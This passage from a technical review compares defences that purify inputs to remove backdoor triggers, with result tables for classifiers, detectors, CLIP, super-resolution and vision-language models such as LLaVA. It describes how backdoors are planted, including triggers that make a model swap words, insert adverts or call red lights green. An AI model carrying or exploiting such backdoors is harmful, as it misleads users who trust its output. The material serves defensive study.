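1. Shrink the image by a random factor and enlarge it with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail in a single pass. If the classifier's answer changes, return the new image.
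2. If the answer stays the same, split the enlarged image into bands of spatial frequency. Remove one band at a time and query the classifier on each result. If any removal changes the answer, return the version missing the highest such band, after sharpening its edges.

If nothing changes the answer, the defender assumes the image is clean and uses the original. The table gives averages over ten attacks for the version that uses the Real-ESRGAN super-resolution network. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

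| Test set | Defence | Seconds per image | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lite-BD | 0.05 | 88.2 | 7.2 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZIP | 1.70 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SampDetox | 6.17 | 77.9 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lite-BD | 0.07 | 73.4 | 11.3 | 64.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ZIP | 1.35 | 86.7 | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SampDetox | 7.13 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 71.3 |
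| GTSRB | Lite-BD | 0.09 | 82.6 | 20.0 | 68.0 |
| GTSRB | ZIP | 1.74 | 92.9 | 38.0 | 70.3 |
| GTSRB | SampDetox | 5.91 | 87.5 | 24.2 | 78.3 |

Miah and Bi conclude that Lite-BD is 34 times faster than ZIP on CIFAR-10 and 123 times faster than SampDetox. Two slow runs somewhat inflate the comparison with ZIP, which took between 0.99 and 1.15 seconds per image for eight of the attacks but 2.42 and 6.38 seconds for the other two. Since ZIP does the same work on every image, those two runs probably shared the machine with other tasks. Without them, Lite-BD is about 20 times faster than ZIP.

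Its speed also depends on the image. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.02 seconds against BadNet, where shrinking and enlarging usually sufficed, and 0.11 seconds against SIG's stripes, which usually needed the second stage. A clean image whose label doesn't change also goes through both stages, so ordinary traffic would probably take closer to 0.11 seconds per image. Tiling may remove the advantage for small images that arrive in bulk, since its 33-fold gain would cut ZIP's time from 1.04 seconds to about 0.03 seconds per image.

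The defence treats any change of answer as a sign of a trigger, which explains much of the lost clean accuracy. Each additional frequency band it removes can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the defence then keeps the wrong answer. Average clean accuracy fell by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, 11 on GTSRB and 20 on Fashion-MNIST.

Lite-BD's largest advantage in removing triggers was against patch attacks. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a 6×6-pixel BadNet patch defeated ZIP every time, SampDetox 98.8% of the time and Lite-BD 2.4% of the time. The Lite-BD paper suggests that the diffusion models rebuild a patch of this size. However, halving the image still leaves a patch of about 3×3 pixels, so Lite-BD may work mainly because the classifier had learned the patch at one exact size. The ten attacks tested did not include PhysicalBA, whose backdoor also responds to resized patches.

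## How the defences compare on image classifiers

How the defences rank depends on which attacks are tested. For example, the 6×6 patch defeats ZIP and SampDetox but not Lite-BD. Only one published test seems to cover ZIP, DataElixir, SampDetox and SemPurify together. Yu and colleagues ran it in October 2026 to evaluate their own method, SemPurify, so they had an interest in the result.

### Six defences against five attacks

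Yu and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Imagenette, poisoning 5% of the training images. Two of their attacks, BadNet and PhysicalBA, add a patch with a random pattern, 2×2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 9×9 pixels on Imagenette. Blended mixes a random pattern into the whole image at 20% strength. Semantic Blended mixes in a cartoon at 10% strength, using Hello Kitty for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and a blue elephant for Imagenette. The fifth attack, WaNet, warps the image.

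The test also includes two defences that use no diffusion model: ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads the image, and BDMAE, which refills suspicious areas with a masked autoencoder. Yu and colleagues left out methods that need clean images from the task, and they count BDFirewall among these. The table gives CA / ASR / PA in percent, averaged over the five attacks. (The clean accuracy without a defence also counts a classifier with no backdoor.)

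| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1 | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9 | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 |
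| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 |

SemPurify has the highest PA on all three test sets. Its lead over ZIP is 10 to 13 points on the two sets of small images but only 4 points on Imagenette. BDMAE and DataElixir usually keep more clean accuracy because they leave many images, or large parts of them, unchanged.

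The methods differ most on traffic signs (GTSRB). SampDetox lowers clean accuracy by 46 points. DataElixir keeps it at 95% and has an ASR of 14%, but only a third of triggered signs get their true label, and about half get a label that is neither the true one nor the attacker's. DataElixir purifies only the images it flags, so its damage to signs lowers PA but barely affects CA.

The PA column seems to mix two counting rules. Against Blended on Imagenette, the undefended classifier has a PA of 10.26%, which includes the tenth of images that belong to the target class. With SampDetox, the PA is 1.90% and the ASR is 97.71%. The classifier would still label nearly all the target-class images correctly after SampDetox, so the 1.90% must exclude them. BDMAE and DataElixir show the same pattern. Counting the missing images would raise the average PA of these three methods by at most five or six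 points, and SemPurify would still lead.

### Patch triggers

Small patches are the easiest triggers to remove. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, all four diffusion defences reduced the ASR of both patch attacks to about 4% or less, so they differ mainly in how much accuracy they preserve.

BDMAE did best on traffic signs (GTSRB), with a PA of 97.72% against BadNet and 97.03% against PhysicalBA, compared with 92.77% and 93.01% for SemPurify. A method that finds the patch can replace it without changing the rest of the sign, while SemPurify redraws the whole image. On Imagenette, SampDetox slightly outscored SemPurify against BadNet, with a PA of 84.42% compared with 83.18%.

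PhysicalBA is harder to defend against on Imagenette, where 46% of attacks still worked against DataElixir, 31% against SampDetox and 21% against BDMAE. ZIP and SemPurify reduced the success rate to between 7% and 8%. ShrinkPad raised it from 69% to 85%, probably because it turns the trigger into a form that the classifier was trained on. Shi and colleagues saw the same effect, with a rise from 73% to 97%.

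The GTSRB version of PhysicalBA in Yu and colleagues' October 2026 test may not be a real PhysicalBA attack. PhysicalBA trains the classifier on flipped, shrunken and padded images, so the classifier should tolerate ShrinkPad, as the PhysicalBA classifiers on the other two datasets did. On GTSRB, however, ShrinkPad cut the attack's success rate to 3.04% and clean accuracy to 43.87%. In Shi and colleagues' test on GTSRB, ShrinkPad stopped none of the PhysicalBA attacks and clean accuracy was 97.41%. Yu and colleagues' GTSRB classifier reacted to ShrinkPad as their BadNet classifier did, so their PhysicalBA results on GTSRB are probably for a second ordinary patch attack.

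### Image-wide triggers

Results vary much more when the trigger covers the whole image. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Test set | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | DataElixir | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 30.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Blended | GTSRB | 3.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Blended | Imagenette | 10.5 | 57.0 | 4.6 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 0.3 |
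| Semantic Blended | CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 97.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Semantic Blended | GTSRB | 29.3 | 98.2 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| Semantic Blended | Imagenette | 2.5 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.2 | 57.3 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 3.0 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 56.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

DataElixir and SampDetox stop Blended on small images but fail almost completely on Imagenette. SampDetox seems to fail there because its light noise alters small images heavily but hardly changes large ones or their triggers. On the Blended classifiers, it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1 point on Imagenette. Yu and colleagues attribute DataElixir's failures to its detector, which lets triggered images through unpurified. ZIP blurs every image, and the averaging cancels most of a random pattern at any image size.

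The order reverses for Semantic Blended on Imagenette. SampDetox and DataElixir stop nearly all of these attacks, while 16% still work against ZIP and 6% against SemPurify. ZIP and SemPurify do worse because they rely on a blur, which keeps the broad shapes of a cartoon. The success of SampDetox and DataElixir is less informative, because Yu and colleagues blended the cartoon in at half the strength of the random pattern. This made the backdoor weaker, and only 84% of attacks worked without a defence, compared with almost 100% for Blended. Testing the cartoon at 20% strength would show whether light noise handles cartoons better than random patterns.

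Against Semantic Blended attacks on Imagenette, BDMAE had an ASR of only 0.7%, but its PA was also low, with the classifier giving just 43% of the triggered images their true label.

Against WaNet, both blur-based methods lost a lot of clean accuracy. ZIP's fell from 88% to 59% on CIFAR-10, and SemPurify's fell from 98% to 82% on GTSRB. These drops may be specific to the classifiers tested, since *Lite-BD* reports 87.9% clean accuracy for ZIP on a WaNet classifier for CIFAR-10, the same as for other attacks.

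### Why a faithful image can still carry the trigger

Yu and colleagues also used three scores to measure how closely each purified image resembles the original. SSIM is the similarity index that SampDetox also uses. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares pixel values and is measured in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and 0 means no difference. Each cell gives PSNR / SSIM / LPIPS.

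| Defence | No attack | Blended | Semantic Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 8.4 / 0.15 / 0.54 | 8.6 / 0.05 / 0.69 | 8.7 / 0.14 / 0.56 | 8.3 / 0.15 / 0.56 |
| BDMAE | 30.4 / 0.93 / 0.05 | 26.7 / 0.82 / 0.18 | 29.3 / 0.92 / 0.07 | 40.4 / 0.99 / 0.01 |
| ZIP | 24.8 / 0.70 / 0.13 | 22.3 / 0.33 / 0.47 | 20.0 / 0.51 / 0.32 | 25.4 / 0.72 / 0.14 |
| DataElixir | 21.8 / 0.60 / 0.19 | 18.2 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 9.0 / 0.19 / 0.66 | 21.9 / 0.61 / 0.20 |
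| SampDetox | 26.5 / 0.76 / 0.07 | 21.1 / 0.40 / 0.12 | 26.5 / 0.74 / 0.09 | 26.7 / 0.76 / 0.09 |
| SemPurify | 28.1 / 0.86 / 0.05 | 23.3 / 0.45 / 0.20 | 19.8 / 0.56 / 0.24 | 27.6 / 0.86 / 0.07 |

BDMAE has the best scores in most columns, but it let through more attacks on average than any other defence in the test. Against WaNet its PSNR is 40.4 dB, so a typical pixel changed by only about 2 of 255 brightness levels, and 57% of WaNet attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked. Yu and colleagues conclude that a defence that fails to find the trigger returns an image very similar to the triggered one.

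For triggered images, this comparison appears to use the input with its trigger as the reference, not the clean photograph. If so, a perfect purifier would score only about 22 dB, because blending a random pattern into a photograph at 20% strength produces an image about that far from the original. ZIP and SemPurify score close to that. BDMAE's 26.7 dB is too high for a clean result, so part of the pattern must remain.

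However, a score near 22 dB does not prove that the trigger is gone. SampDetox scores 21.1 dB, and Yu and colleagues report visible noise in its output. DataElixir's 9.0 dB for Semantic Blended is also odd, because it corresponds to a typical error of about 90 brightness levels, yet the classifier recognised 74% of the purified Imagenette pictures.

The "No attack" column is easier to interpret, because any change to a clean image is unwanted. SemPurify changes clean images less than the other three diffusion defences, and on small images it also keeps more clean accuracy than ZIP and SampDetox. ShrinkPad's poor scores are weak evidence that it damages image content, since moving a picture by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value.

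### The same defence in different papers

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP on the same three test sets with the same classifier design. Three of their attacks, BadNet, PhysicalBA and Blended, also appear in the October 2026 test. The table gives CA / PA in percent, averaged over these three attacks.

| Test set | ZIP in its own paper | ZIP in the October 2026 test | SemPurify in the October 2026 test |
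|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 72.5 | 80.7 / 75.7 | 88.0 / 86.6 |
| GTSRB | 95.8 / 90.7 | 86.3 / 81.6 | 93.6 / 90.1 |
| Imagenette | 84.2 / 83.0 | 83.6 / 82.1 | 85.8 / 84.3 |

The two tests of ZIP agree closely on Imagenette but differ by about nine points on GTSRB, where ZIP's own paper reports that it matches or slightly beats SemPurify. For BadNet on GTSRB, clean accuracy is 96.18% in one paper and 89.85% in the other. The most likely cause is a difference in settings. Shi and colleagues used only a blur on traffic signs. If Yu and colleagues also used greyscale, as ZIP does on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model would have had to regenerate part of the signs' colour.

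ZIP did worse on all three measures in Yu and colleagues' later test than in its own paper, even though its reported ASR against BadNet on GTSRB was lower in the later test (3.63%, compared with 6.19%). The 6.19% apparently includes target-class images, which Yu and colleagues leave out, and only about half a percentage point of it comes from the backdoor.

The Blended attack on CIFAR-10 shows the size of this effect. The two papers report nearly the same clean accuracy (72.62% and 72.65%) and PA (57.98% and 58.14%) for ZIP, but the ASR is 7.75% in one and 1.60% in the other. If the classifier recognises about 60% of the target class, including that class in the ASR adds roughly six points, which would account for the difference.

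For SampDetox, three groups have published CIFAR-10 results. Each cell gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

| Attack | Own paper | October 2026 test | Lite-BD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 89.6 / 2.1 / 90.2 | 77.5 / 1.0 / 76.1 | 76.3 / 98.8 / 3.4 |
| Blended | 90.2 / 2.0 / 86.7 | 77.2 / 0.7 / 69.2 | 77.2 / 6.3 / 64.8 |
| WaNet | 89.3 / 5.6 / 88.9 | 76.9 / 0.5 / 74.3 | 78.8 / 5.4 / 73.7 |

In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues state that SampDetox has the best clean accuracy, poisoned accuracy and attack success rate among the defences they compared. The other two groups both measured SampDetox's clean accuracy at about 77%, about 12 points lower than in the SampDetox paper. Both were promoting rival methods, but they worked separately and used different classifiers, so their figure deserves more weight. The results for BadNet differ sharply, mostly because the trigger patch was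 2×2 pixels in one test and 6×6 in the other.

The same two groups disagree on GTSRB, where SampDetox's average clean accuracy is 87.5% in the Lite-BD paper and 51.9% in the October 2026 test. Miah and Bi note that their diffusion models for ZIP and SampDetox had been trained on the evaluation datasets, whereas Yu and colleagues allowed no clean images from the task. Training the diffusion model on traffic signs probably accounts for most of the 36-point gap.

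The results also depend on the classifier. Four of the five backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers in the October 2026 test had a clean accuracy of about 88% without a defence, and ShrinkPad lowered it by about 30 points. The PhysicalBA classifier, whose training included randomly flipped and resized images, had a clean accuracy of 94.6%, which ShrinkPad lowered by 3 points. A network trained on images with little variation is likely to be sensitive to any change in its input, so the test may exaggerate how much purification reduces the accuracy of a well-trained model.

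### Attacks outside the head-to-head test

Every comparison of these methods seems to come from a group proposing a new one, which the group usually ranks first. Li and colleagues, for example, report that BDFirewall lowers the ASR by 33.25% and raises PA by 29.64% on average compared with the other defences they tested, across 11 attacks. Rivals' tests of the older methods are still useful, particularly where several groups find the same weakness.

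Each of the ten attacks in the Lite-BD paper either clearly defeats ZIP or clearly fails against it. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ZIP (%) | SampDetox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, 6×6 patch | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Clean-label | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| SIG (smooth stripes) | 92.0 | 30.7 |
| LF (smooth computed pattern) | 74.8 | 40.0 |
| Average of the other six | 6.2 | 5.1 |

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks correct. LF is the smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues designed to avoid high frequencies. The other six attacks include Blended and WaNet, which are also in the October 2026 test.

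This explains most of the difference between ZIP's average ASR on CIFAR-10 in the two papers, 40.4% and 2.7%. The October 2026 test doesn't include large patches on small images, clean-label attacks or strong smooth patterns. SemPurify starts with the same kind of blur as ZIP, so the absence of these four attacks is an obvious gap in the evidence for it. Attackers also design triggers to survive purification, so results on fixed attacks give an upper bound on protection.

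Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found that ZIP was weak against larger patches and clean-label attacks when they compared it with TRIM, their region-replacing defence. On CIFAR-10, 5.6% of BadNet attacks and 23.7% of physical patch attacks succeeded against ZIP with 3×3-pixel patches, compared with 39.1% and 71.1% with 7×7 patches. Clean-label attacks succeeded 88.2% of the time even with the smaller patch. In these attacks, the attacker often distorts the poisoned images so that the network has to rely on the trigger, which might make it respond even to faint traces of the trigger left in the image.

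One of their results contradicts the other papers. They found that 88.1% of Blended attacks succeeded against ZIP on ImageNet-10, but Yu and colleagues report 4.6% on Imagenette and Shi and colleagues report 8.4%. The two image sets are probably almost the same, since both have ten ImageNet classes and nearly identical numbers of training and test images.

A wrong value of λ, the setting that relaxes ZIP's constraint, could produce such a result. If Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the value for patch triggers for every attack, 88% would be unsurprising, since 93% of Blended attacks succeeded when the constraint was not relaxed. Their Blended trigger may also have been a small patch instead of a full-size pattern.

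The tests also varied the attacker's goal. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to a different wrong class, and in an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts as a success. ZIP's average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.0% for a single target label to 19.0% for all-to-all attacks and 19.3% for untargeted ones. The backdoor may not have caused any of the untargeted errors, since the classifier also mislabelled 20.9% of clean images after ZIP. TRIM's untargeted ASR of 4.0% is hard to explain, because the classifier mislabelled 20.0% of clean images after TRIM in the same test.

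## Object detectors, image encoders and generative models

A classifier can still label an image correctly after a diffusion model has redrawn its details. Many other models depend on those details, and their output is not a single label, so researchers need other ways to measure what a defence preserves.

### Object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each class, average precision combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of real objects it finds, over all confidence cut-offs. The mAP is the mean of these values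 over all classes.

A small error lowers this measure more for small objects than for large ones. If an object is 20 pixels wide and redrawn edges shift its box sideways by 7 pixels, the IoU falls to 13/27, or 0.48, and the detection counts as wrong. The same shift for an object 200 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.93.

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan et al., 2026) considers three attacks on object detectors. In a misclassification attack, the trigger makes the detector label the objects in the picture "person". In a disappearance attack, the detector misses objects of a chosen class, and in a generation attack, it reports a nonexistent object at the trigger's position. For a detector, ASR is the share of attempts that have the intended effect.

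Only the misclassification attack lowered mAP substantially. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, it cut the YOLO detector's mAP from 52.8% to 0.4%. The disappearance attack lowered mAP only from 54.0% to 52.4%, and the generation attack from 53.0% to 52.8%, although both had an ASR of almost 100%.

ODPure purifies an image as follows:

1. Make 45 damaged copies, using 15 kinds of corruption (such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression) at three strengths each.
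2. Restore each copy with DiffBIR, which first removes the damage and then uses Stable Diffusion to regenerate fine detail.
3. Run the suspect detector on all 45 restored copies and pool the boxes.
4. Within each class, group boxes that lie close together. The distance between two boxes is 1 − IoU plus a term for how far apart their centres are, and neighbours must be within 0.5.
5. Discard groups without enough boxes, with the minimum set at 10, and keep the most confident box from each remaining group.

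The method relies on real objects reappearing in most copies and on triggers surviving only some corruptions. To test the restoration step, Zeng and colleagues blurred COCO images containing a 29×29-pixel chessboard trigger for the disappearance attack. The blur alone cut mAP from 78.3% to 42.8% and left an ASR of 34.5%. Restoration raised mAP to 51.5% and lowered the ASR to 30.0%.

The starting figure of 78.3% is probably a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same detector has an mAP of 52.4% on these images without a defence. If the lower figure is correct, restoration recovered nearly all the accuracy that the blur removed.

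The paper also tests the disappearance attack with parts of the method missing. VOC is a smaller set of photographs with 20 object classes.

| Version | VOC: mAP (%) | VOC: ASR (%) | COCO: mAP (%) | COCO: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6 | 96.5 | 52.4 | 99.9 |
| One blurred copy, restored | 72.8 | 37.4 | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| 45 copies, no restoration | 51.5 | 88.2 | 51.4 | 94.5 |
| 45 restored copies, one picked at random | 69.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 | 38.4 |
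| Full method | 76.7 | 20.8 | 54.1 | 25.4 |

Without restoration, pooling 45 damaged copies barely weakens the attack, because most of the corruptions don't disable the chessboard trigger. On COCO, restoration lowers the ASR by 69 points and raises mAP by less than three. The diffusion stage removes most of the triggers, as it does when ZIP defends against Blended on large images.

The single blurred copy does nearly as well as the full method on COCO with a forty-fifth of the computation, but Zeng and colleagues picked that blur because it worked best against this trigger. A zero-shot defender could not know which blur would work best, and using many corruptions avoids having to guess.

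The purified images sometimes gave a higher mAP than the baseline without an attack. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the restoration sharpening the original photographs. Pooling probably contributes more, since the baseline scored 72.0% on VOC, one restored copy 72.8%, and the full method 76.7%.

### Which triggers survive in enough copies

The method keeps a group of boxes if they come from at least about 10 of the 45 copies, so a trigger has to work in about 10 copies to create a false object and in about 36 to hide a real one. Because the method groups each class separately, it can also return two labels for one object. If 15 copies label an animal "person" and 30 label it "dog", both boxes remain.

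The table gives the ASR before and after the defence, averaged over two detectors (YOLO and Faster R-CNN) and both photo collections. Zeng and colleagues chose the white patch and the Poké Ball sticker as triggers to challenge their own method.

| Trigger | Misclassification (%) | Disappearance (%) | Generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 92 → 9 | 87 → 23 | 90 → 0 |
| Poké Ball sticker | 94 → 33 | 83 → 25 | 98 → 16 |
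| Solid white patch | 91 → 65 | 76 → 41 | 87 → 49 |

The white patch is the hardest trigger to remove, even though it was smaller than the chessboard in two of the three attacks (15×15 pixels against 29×29). Blurring turns a fine chessboard grey but leaves the middle of a white square white. ODPure reduces the white patch's ASR by at most about 56% in the twelve tests, from 86.6% to 38.5%, although Zeng and colleagues state that the reduction is more than 60%.

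With the white patch, hiding objects is the least successful attack after purification, as the grouping rule would suggest, but the chessboard results do not follow this order. Some of the remaining disappearances may be ordinary misses, where the detector fails to detect a person because the restoration altered them. That would explain why the rate stays near 25% for both the chessboard and the sticker.

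Against the misclassification attack on COCO, ZIP's ASR was 2.8%, close to ODPure's 1.5%, but its mAP was much lower, at 30.6% compared with 52.0% for ODPure.

For each image, ODPure takes about 15 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card and queries the detector 45 times. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for offline audits and for cleaning datasets. They also propose a faster diffusion model for vehicles, but have not tested one.

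### Image encoders

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use. CLIP, the best-known example, can classify a photograph by finding the class description that matches it best. Yu and colleagues tested purification on CLIP with BadCLIP, an attack whose trigger is a nearly invisible change to the image. BadCLIP exploits prompt learning, in which a user adapts CLIP to a task by tuning the text prompt with a few labelled examples.

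The task is still classification, so the metrics are still clean accuracy (CA), ASR and poisoned accuracy (PA). Caltech101 contains images of 101 kinds of object, and OxfordPets contains images of 37 cat and dog breeds. Each cell gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

| Defence | Caltech101 | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 98.3 / 2.6 | 96.0 / 99.3 / 5.5 |
| ShrinkPad | 91.7 / 0.9 / 91.0 | 93.4 / 47.9 / 51.3 |
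| BDMAE | 86.2 / 35.6 / 58.0 | 86.8 / 49.3 / 49.0 |
| ZIP | 90.7 / 1.1 / 90.7 | 90.2 / 5.7 / 90.4 |
| DataElixir | 90.4 / 0.3 / 91.3 | 95.0 / 6.3 / 91.4 |
| SampDetox | 90.6 / 0.3 / 91.2 | 89.3 / 4.1 / 92.1 |
| SemPurify | 91.3 / 0.2 / 91.3 | 93.4 / 3.2 / 93.3 |

All four diffusion defences stop nearly every attack. On Caltech101, they are within a point of each other on both accuracies, and ShrinkPad does about as well. This is an easy test because the attack uses a faint perturbation, the kind of change that diffusion purification handles best. It does not show how well the defences would work against a bright patch on CLIP.

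Distinguishing the pet breeds in OxfordPets takes finer detail than distinguishing the object categories in Caltech101. ZIP lost 5.8 points of clean accuracy on OxfordPets and 1.3 on Caltech101, while SemPurify lost 2.6 and 0.7. DataElixir, which changes only the images it flags, lost the least on OxfordPets.

### Super-resolution models

A super-resolution model turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. Its backdoor makes it output a picture chosen by the attacker, so there is no label to check. Yu and colleagues compare pictures by their structural similarity (SSIM) and define two scores:

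- Clean similarity compares the model's output for a purified clean input with the true high-resolution picture. Higher is better.
- Poison similarity compares the model's output for a purified triggered input with the attacker's target picture. Lower is better.

They attacked a model called EDSR and tested it on Set14, which has only 14 pictures. The attacker's target was a black bug.

| Defence | Clean similarity | Poison similarity |
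|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Every defence visibly reduces quality, including SemPurify, which has the best scores. A super-resolution model relies on the fine detail in its input, and purification replaces some of that detail with detail generated by the diffusion model.

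Poison similarity is a coarse measure. DataElixir scores 0.21 and SemPurify 0.20, but Yu and colleagues report that the bug remained visible in their example pictures with every defence except SemPurify. Two unrelated pictures can also have an SSIM above zero, so the lowest achievable score is unclear.

The two scores also don't measure how closely the output for a purified triggered input matches the correct high-resolution picture, as a counterpart of poisoned accuracy would. Poison similarity falls whenever the output stops resembling the bug, even if the new output is also wrong.

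A defender might not need the suspect model here, because SemPurify's restoration network was built for super-resolution and could enlarge the picture directly.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in text, so an attacker can change a single word and leave the rest of the answer believable. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in LLaVA, an open model that describes images and answers questions about them. One swaps a word in the description, such as "cat" for "dog", and the other adds a sentence advertising a website. An attack counts as successful if the output contains the intended change.

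They then purified the images with ZIP. The table gives the ASR before and after, measured on 100 pictures.

| Trigger | Swapped word (%) | Added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99 → 66 | 100 → 100 |
| Watermark | 94 → 39 | 96 → 37 |
| Logo | 98 → 22 | 100 → 35 |
| Faint noise | 80 → 71 | 41 → 35 |
| Average | 93 → 50 | 84 → 52 |

ZIP helped against watermarks and logos but much less against patches. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, the patch is still recognisable after purification, so the diffusion model restored the trigger along with the scene.

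The noise row is a poor test of the defence because the backdoor was faulty. Even without a trigger, the model swapped the word for 56% of clean pictures, and ZIP raised this to 73%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model responds to errors in the restored pictures as if they were the trigger.

The tests of ZIP used BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how much of the wording matches a reference text, to check that purification left the descriptions intact. ZIP hardly changed either score. But one wrong word in a long description barely affects these scores, so they could not show whether the diffusion model had changed a small but important detail. In a separate test without ZIP, the trigger was a 50 km/h speed-limit sign, which made the backdoored model describe red traffic lights as green in every attacked picture. A purifier that worked perfectly would preserve that sign, leaving the trigger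 in place.

In a broader test, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA on 3,000 examples, half of them with a trigger, so that it would output a fixed phrase when it saw the trigger (*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*). They scored ordinary answers by their agreement with people's answers (V-score) and descriptions by their similarity to human captions, with more weight on distinctive words (CIDEr).

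The table gives the ASR in percent for questions from VQAv2 and for captions of COCO photographs. ISSBA adds a slightly different invisible pattern to each image. TrojVLM and VLOOD, which were designed for vision-language models, used patches here.

| Attack | Questions: SampDetox | Questions: ZIP | Captions: SampDetox | Captions: ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 94.5 | 80.5 | 40.6 | 34.3 |
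| Blended (cartoon) | 98.8 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 65.2 |
| ISSBA | 98.0 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 54.7 |
| WaNet | 95.3 | 7.0 | 87.5 | 5.9 |
| TrojVLM | 98.4 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| VLOOD | 99.6 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 89.5 |

These results are far worse than those on image classifiers, even though ZIP used 8×8 blocks, the strongest blur tested in its own paper. WaNet is the exception. Zhang and colleagues trained it without the extra disturbed images that normally stop a network from relying on pixel-level artefacts, and ZIP replaces pixel-level detail.

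Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to how the backdoor works. LLaVA turns a picture into tokens and assigns some attention to each of these and to each word of the question. In a backdoored model, the tokens that contain the trigger draw attention away from the question. When they spread the model's attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was unchanged. Increasingly strong transformations of the picture barely reduced the attack success rate.

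The training set-up could also contribute. The attacker changed only a small adapter between a frozen image encoder and the language model. An encoder trained to recognise objects in pictures of mixed quality may produce similar features for degraded and sharp patches, and the adapter would then respond to both. The triggers were large as well, with a 30-pixel patch for BadNet.

ZIP's results also varied between models. On question answering, 98% of BadNet attacks still worked against Qwen2-VL after ZIP, but only 28% against InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's V-score on clean pictures fell from 66 to 52, so part of the protection came with worse answers on those pictures.

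Defences that act inside the model do better. Zhang and colleagues' CleanSight compares the model's attention with its attention on 200 clean examples and hides the image tokens that draw too much attention. With its usual settings, it kept ASR to about 5% or less against ordinary attacks and at most 7.4% against attackers who had trained the backdoor to evade it. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also removes image tokens that attract abnormal attention.

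Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on CleanSight, tested both methods in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. PurMM and CleanSight stopped every BadNet attack, but 50.0% of TrojVLM attacks still worked against PurMM and 11.7% against CleanSight. The researchers' new method removes the backdoor from the weights and stopped both attacks completely. It needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning and a few clean examples, while PurMM and CleanSight need access to the model's internal computations, so a user who can only send pictures to someone else's model can't use any of the three.
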